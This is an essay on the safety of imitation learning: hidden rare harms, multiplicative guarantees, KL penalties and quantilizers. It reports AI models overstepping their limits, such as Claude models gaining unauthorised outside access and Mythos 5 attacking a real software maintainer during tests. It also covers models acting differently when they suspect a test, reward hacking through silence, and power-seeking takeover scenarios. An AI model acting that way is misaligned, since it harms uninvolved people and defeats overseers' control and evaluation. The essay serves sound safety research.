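The simplest safety argument for imitation is that an agent that copies people will do only what people would do. The AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano presents this argument, then argues against it, in his Arbital essay *Against mimicry*. An agent that copies its user wouldn't plot to take over the world unless the user would. Cohen and Hutter apply the argument to human extinction in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*. No person has ever gained total control over humanity, and very few people would accept extinction if they had. An agent that took control and then allowed extinction would therefore be a very poor imitation of a person and easy to tell apart from one.

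The argument is sound if every sequence of situations and actions is exactly as likely with the agent acting as with a person. Any harmful event is then equally likely, because its probability is the sum of the probabilities of the sequences that contain it. The agent would still copy people's carelessness and malice. If people cause some accident in one attempt in a million, a developer who runs the agent a million times should expect about one. The match also covers only the kinds of jobs that the demonstrators had.

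No trained agent matches people exactly, and per-step scores reveal very little about the rare actions where a mismatch could matter most.

### How a harmful action hides in a good score

Suppose an imitator copies people perfectly, except that at every step it moves a probability of 0.0001 to a harmful action that no demonstrator ever takes. Every other action becomes 0.9999 times as likely as before, so the average log loss rises by $-\ln 0.9999$, or about 0.0001 nats (a nat is the unit of log loss with natural logarithms). Top-choice accuracy doesn't change at all. But the chance that a 10,000-step attempt contains the harmful action is

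$$1 - 0.9999^{10{,}000} \approx 63\%.$$

For comparison, the search that Jacob and colleagues added to their chess network lowered its log loss by up to 0.022, about 220 times as much. If the harm is irreversible, a single occurrence does permanent damage, and even an agent that is good at recovering from its mistakes can't undo it.

The error barely raises log loss, because log loss depends only on the probabilities the imitator assigns to actions that people took. The excess log loss is the KL divergence from people to the imitator, which is 0.0001 per step here. The divergence from the imitator to people is infinite, because the imitator sometimes does something that people never do. Behaviour cloning makes the first divergence small, but the reverse divergence can still be arbitrarily large.

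A developer could instead run the agent and count harmful actions. Suppose there are none in 100,000 independent test steps. The highest rate $p$ still compatible with this at 95% confidence satisfies $(1-p)^{100{,}000} = 0.05$, which gives about 3 in 100,000. At that rate, 26% of 10,000-step attempts would contain at least one harmful action. Showing that fewer than 1% do would take about 3 million steps without a harmful action, and showing that fewer than one in a million do would take about 3 million attempts without one. Steps within an attempt also tend to resemble each other, so they provide less evidence than the same number of independent steps.

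If the policy outputs probabilities, the developer can check the probability of a known harmful action without waiting for the agent to take it. But this works only for actions that someone has thought to list, and some harms result from a series of steps, each of which looks harmless.

The rate of a rare event also depends heavily on which attempts are counted. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search of about 481 million transcripts for cases as severe as four known incidents, in which the company's Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real outside systems. The search found only those four, or less than one per 100 million transcripts. But all four happened in cybersecurity tests that a misconfiguration had connected to the internet. An earlier scan of about 141,000 transcripts, chosen because the model might have had internet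 access during such a test, found three of them, or one per 47,000. The higher rate is more relevant to someone running that kind of test.

### Additive and multiplicative guarantees

Most guarantees for imitation are additive. They limit the *total variation distance* $d$ between people's trajectories and the imitator's, which is the largest difference in probability that any event can have:

$$d = \max_{E}\,\lvert P_{\text{imitator}}(E) - P_{\text{people}}(E)\rvert.$$

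With $d = 0.01$, an event that happens in 30% of people's attempts happens in 29% to 31% of the imitator's. This guarantee is useful for ordinary success and failure, but for an event that people cause once in a billion attempts, it allows the imitator any rate up to about 1%.

A multiplicative guarantee limits the ratio of the two probabilities instead:

| Chance when people act | Highest chance if $d = 0.01$ | Highest chance if the ratio is at most 2 |
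|---|---|---|
| 10% | 11% | 20% |
| 1% | 2% | 2% |
| One in a billion | About 1% | Two in a billion |
| Never | 1% | Never |

Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, explain why the ratio between probabilities matters for safety. People routinely tolerate one-in-ten risks, but they keep the chance of most devastating events well below 1%. Raising a risk from one in a billion to 1% is therefore much more worrying than raising it from 1% to 2%, although both add about one percentage point.

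Additive guarantees can cover rare events if $d$ is small enough, but this requires a lot of data. In the earlier example with a million candidate policies, 1,000 demonstrations limited departures from the demonstrator's path to 1.7% of attempts. Limiting them to one in a million attempts would take about 17 million demonstrations.

A different weakness of multiplicative guarantees is that ratios compound across steps. If the imitator is 1.01 times as likely as a person to take each action in a 1,000-step sequence, it is $1.01^{1000}$, or about 21,000, times as likely to produce the whole sequence. An event with a one-in-a-billion chance under a person's control could then happen about once in 48,000 attempts. Keeping the overall ratio below 2 would require a per-step ratio of at most about 1.0007.

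Such a ratio is also hard to establish from recordings, because it has to hold for actions that people almost never take. If an action is missing from 100,000 recorded steps, its true rate could be zero or 1 in 100,000, and there is no way to tell which from the recordings. The coverage measure for language models doesn't help either, because it detects responses to which the model gives too little probability, while safety depends on those to which it gives too much.

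### An imitator that asks when it is unsure

Cohen, Hutter and Nanda designed an imitator that avoids this problem by underestimating probabilities on purpose. It keeps a list of possible models of the demonstrator, each with a weight that rises when the model predicts the demonstrator's choices well. At each step, it does the following:

1. Select the models whose weights are high enough to take seriously. A setting called $\alpha$ determines the cut-off.
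2. Give each action the lowest probability that any of these models gives it.
3. Use the leftover probability to ask the demonstrator to choose.

Suppose one model gives actions A, B and C probabilities of 70%, 30% and 0%, and another gives them 50%, 49% and 1%. The imitator picks A 50% of the time, B 30% and C 0%, and asks the demonstrator the other 20% of the time. It never takes C by itself because, under one plausible model, the demonstrator never would.

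If the true model is among those the imitator considers plausible, the imitator never picks an action on its own more often than the demonstrator would. Asking the demonstrator with probability $q$ adds $q$ times the demonstrator's own probability of taking the action. Any action is therefore at most $1 + q$ times as likely as it would be with the demonstrator acting alone, and an action the demonstrator never takes has probability zero.

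These ratios compound as well, so $q$ has to fall over time. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda proved that it does, in that the expected sum of $q^3$ over infinitely many steps is finite. They tested the method on an invented travel agency with three clients, who would quit if they could tell that their restaurant recommendations no longer matched their tastes. The imitator started with about half a million possible models of the agent. Over roughly 12,000 recommendations, it queried the agent an average of 487 times, and no client quit in any of 20 runs.

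Unlike most theory on imitation, these results don't assume that the agent can start again after a failure, so they are more relevant to irreversible harm, such as an agent crashing its only car.

Under the main safety theorem, an event that is unlikely enough when the demonstrator acts is also unlikely when the imitator acts. But the bound is far too loose to use. Even with only two actions, ten steps, $\alpha$ set to 0.05, and half of the initial weight on the true model, the theorem does not constrain an event's probability under the imitator unless its probability under the demonstrator is below about $10^{-199}$.

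The method also needs a list of models that includes the true demonstrator, which Cohen, Hutter and Nanda call infeasible in many contexts. And someone has to be available to answer, which may be difficult when a decision can't wait.

### Robots that copy only the failures

Christiano's objection is about agents that can't do what the person does. Suppose a person stacks some blocks in about three seconds, succeeding 95% of the time and knocking the pile over the other 5%. A robot can also stack the blocks, but it needs ten seconds. It can knock the pile over just as the person does.

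By many measures, this robot imitates the person best by failing every time. The person fails 5% of the time and never stacks slowly, so the robot's behaviour overlaps with the person's by 5% if it always fails and by 0% if it always succeeds slowly. The KL divergence from the robot to the person is $\ln(1/0.05) \approx 3$ nats if the robot always fails and infinite if it ever succeeds slowly.

The robot that always fails does only things the person would also do, but it does the wrong one 20 times as often. The user wants a slow success, which the person never demonstrates. Christiano concludes that approximate imitation doesn't guarantee that the agent will do only what the user would, and that users wouldn't even want such a guarantee. He thinks it sensible to fall back on maximising some measure of success, but he still wants to find ways to repair direct imitation because maximising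 has its own dangers.

Cohen and Hutter would presumably reply that an advanced imitator can do most of what people do, so it won't face the robot's choice. That is plausible for writing text but less so for a robot with a slow arm. They spend most of their paper answering a different worry, that some part of an advanced imitator could develop its own goals and take over its behaviour. In one version, which they attribute to Eliezer Yudkowsky, predicting people well requires a subroutine that decides what to think about, and that subroutine might seek power over the world to predict more accurately. Cohen and Hutter answer that the subroutine's choices have only ever affected the computation it is part of, so the simplest account of their effects ends when the prediction is produced. The subroutine therefore has no reason to consider anything beyond that point.

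In another version, from Christiano, the predictor takes seriously the idea that intelligent beings are generating its data and will slip in a harmful "mistake" at the right moment. Cohen and Hutter reply that an explanation without such beings is simpler, so a good predictor should prefer it. Both replies depend on judgements about which explanation a trained network would find simpler, and nobody has tested them on an advanced imitator. Even if the replies are right, they address only hijacking and extinction, and an imitator could still make ordinary rare errors, such as the 0.0001 error in the earlier example.

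### Optimising on top of imitation

In computer-use agents, a KL penalty for moving away from the starting model during reinforcement learning made the step score a better guide to average live success. If the starting model imitates people, the penalty might also keep the agent from doing things that people would never do.

*RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) gives a formula for the ideal result of this training:

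$$\pi^*(x) = \frac{\pi_0(x)\,e^{r(x)}}{Z},$$

where $\pi_0(x)$ is the imitation model's probability for response $x$, $r(x)$ is the reward measured in units of the penalty, and $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. Suppose the imitation model gives a harmful response a probability of one in a million, and its reward is 20 units higher than that of any other response. Since $e^{20}$ is about 485 million, the optimised model gives the harmful response 99.8% of the time.

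The penalty for always taking an action that originally had probability $p$ is $\ln(1/p)$, which is 9.2 nats for one in 10,000 and 13.8 nats for one in a million. If $p$ were zero, the penalty would be infinite, so a penalty measured against the actual people would rule out anything they never do. But the penalty is measured against a model of those people, which may give such actions a small probability and therefore a finite penalty.

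*RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) argues that more data won't fix this. It studies an idealised imitator that considers every possible computer program as an explanation of the demonstrator's behaviour and favours shorter ones. One such program behaves like the demonstrator until something unprecedented happens, then pursues maximum reward. Past data can't count against this program, because it makes the same predictions as the true explanation until that event. If the extra instructions take 20 bits, the program gets at least about a millionth of the weight of the true one, so an agent that switches to it diverges from the imitator by at most 13.9 nats. With more data, the unprecedented event only has to be slightly more unusual.

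They also ran an experiment with Mixtral, a language model that imitates text from the web. The agent played a teacher in a written conversation, and its reward was how positive the student's replies sounded. Mixtral wrote the student's part and was also the imitation model. The agent had a total KL budget of 10 or 20 nats for each 256-token conversation.

With a budget of 20 nats, the agent learned to say nothing. An empty line from the teacher usually led to an empty reply, which counted as neutral and earned half the maximum reward. The first few empty lines used most of the budget, because after them Mixtral assigned a high probability to further empty lines. A language-model judge preferred the original Mixtral's conversations to this agent's 89% of the time and to the 10-nat agent's 85% of the time.

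A policy that diverges from the imitation model by 10 nats can consistently do something the model does only once in 22,000 conversations. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues doubt that real teachers stay silent throughout a conversation even that often, so the agent was probably further from real people than from Mixtral, the imitation model. When they made the conversations longer without raising the limit on total divergence, silences were at least as frequent, although the divergence per token was lower. They therefore advise developers to monitor the total divergence over a whole attempt. The experiment used only a handful of training runs, studied a harmless failure, and didn't test the claim that the highest-reward policies are usually simple.

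Limiting the total variation distance would be worse than limiting the KL divergence. With a limit of 0.01, an agent could give the harmful action a 1% probability even if the imitation were perfect and no person ever took that action.

Jessica Taylor's *quantilizer*, which the Machine Intelligence Research Institute announced in *New paper* (2015), limits the ratio instead. It takes the plans that people might choose, ranks them by estimated reward, and picks one at random from the top share $q$. It is therefore at most $1/q$ times as likely as people are to choose any given plan. With $q = 1\%$, a disastrous plan that people choose once in a million times would come up at most once in 10,000. Choosing a whole plan at once matters because the ratios could compound if the agent quantilised each of 1,000 steps separately.

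The guarantee depends on how safe the source of the plans is. If an imitator supplies the plans and gives a disastrous one a probability of one in 10,000, a quantilizer with $q = 1\%$ could choose it 1% of the time, even though no person would ever choose it.

Cohen, Bengio and colleagues propose measuring the KL penalty against an imitator that asks for help when it is uncertain. The probability this imitator assigns to an action never exceeds the demonstrator's, as long as the true model of the demonstrator is among those it gives substantial weight. Limiting the agent's divergence from the imitator then limits its divergence from the demonstrator at least as strictly. Nobody yet knows how to build such an imitator at the scale of a language model. The agent would also sometimes have to stop and ask for help, and it might never reach the best superhuman performance.

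### A model that attacked what it called harmful to attack

In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 on a cybersecurity exercise in which it had to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), internet access was on, the usual cyber safeguards were off, and in 9 of 43 runs the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people or organisations. In the most serious run, it attacked the maintainer of a real software project unrelated to the exercise. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) says that no real-world harm resulted.

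The Mythos 5 incident shows how far a model's answers about an action can differ from what it does during a task. It isn't evidence that imitation alone produces such behaviour, because Mythos 5's training went beyond predicting what people wrote.

Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the situation in a simulation with no internet access. They took the model's summary of its work so far and added up to 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person outside the exercise. They then either let the model continue or asked it directly about the attack. With about four additions, Mythos 5 said more often than not, when asked, that an attack would be harmful and out of scope. But when it continued the task, it attacked in every run they observed, even with all 16 additions. When they also added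 a section telling it not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

Six of the seven models in this experiment frequently attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that an attack would harm real people. The size of the gap depended on the question. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, three models showed a clear gap.

A test that compared the models' answers with people's judgements would have found good agreement but missed the attacks, because it would not have put the models in the middle of a difficult task. Maia-2 had a similar gap in chess, but its training rewarded blunders. The researchers suspect that the gap in Mythos 5 came from training that favoured completing tasks, though they call their evidence indirect because they lack information about how Anthropic trained it.

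They also ran eight models through 100 simulated cybersecurity scenarios. Mythos 5 tried to attack an outside target in 60% of runs, GPT-6 Astra in 32%, and four other models in 0.3% to 8%. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5 never did. GPT-6 Astra's figure is hard to interpret because in 89% of runs its reasoning stated that the results of its actions were fabricated.

The zeros are hard to interpret too. No attacks in 300 runs would still be consistent with a true attack rate of 1%. When GPT-5.5 held back, it mostly cited practical obstacles in its reasoning, so it might attack where attacking is easier. Newer Claude models such as Opus 5.5 suspected much more often than Mythos 5 that they were in an alignment test, and Järviniemi and colleagues can't tell whether the newer models attacked less because of that suspicion or because they were better aligned. The 3-in-100,000 calculation assumes that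 an agent behaves the same way in tests as in use, but a model that recognises tests may behave differently in them.

UK AISI says that test environments must prevent harm whether or not models behave as expected, and it has since tightened its own security and monitoring. If the environment makes a harmful action impossible, the agent can't take that action however it was trained, and no one has to estimate the action's probability from an agreement score. But this works only for actions that the developers anticipated and can block without also blocking the task.
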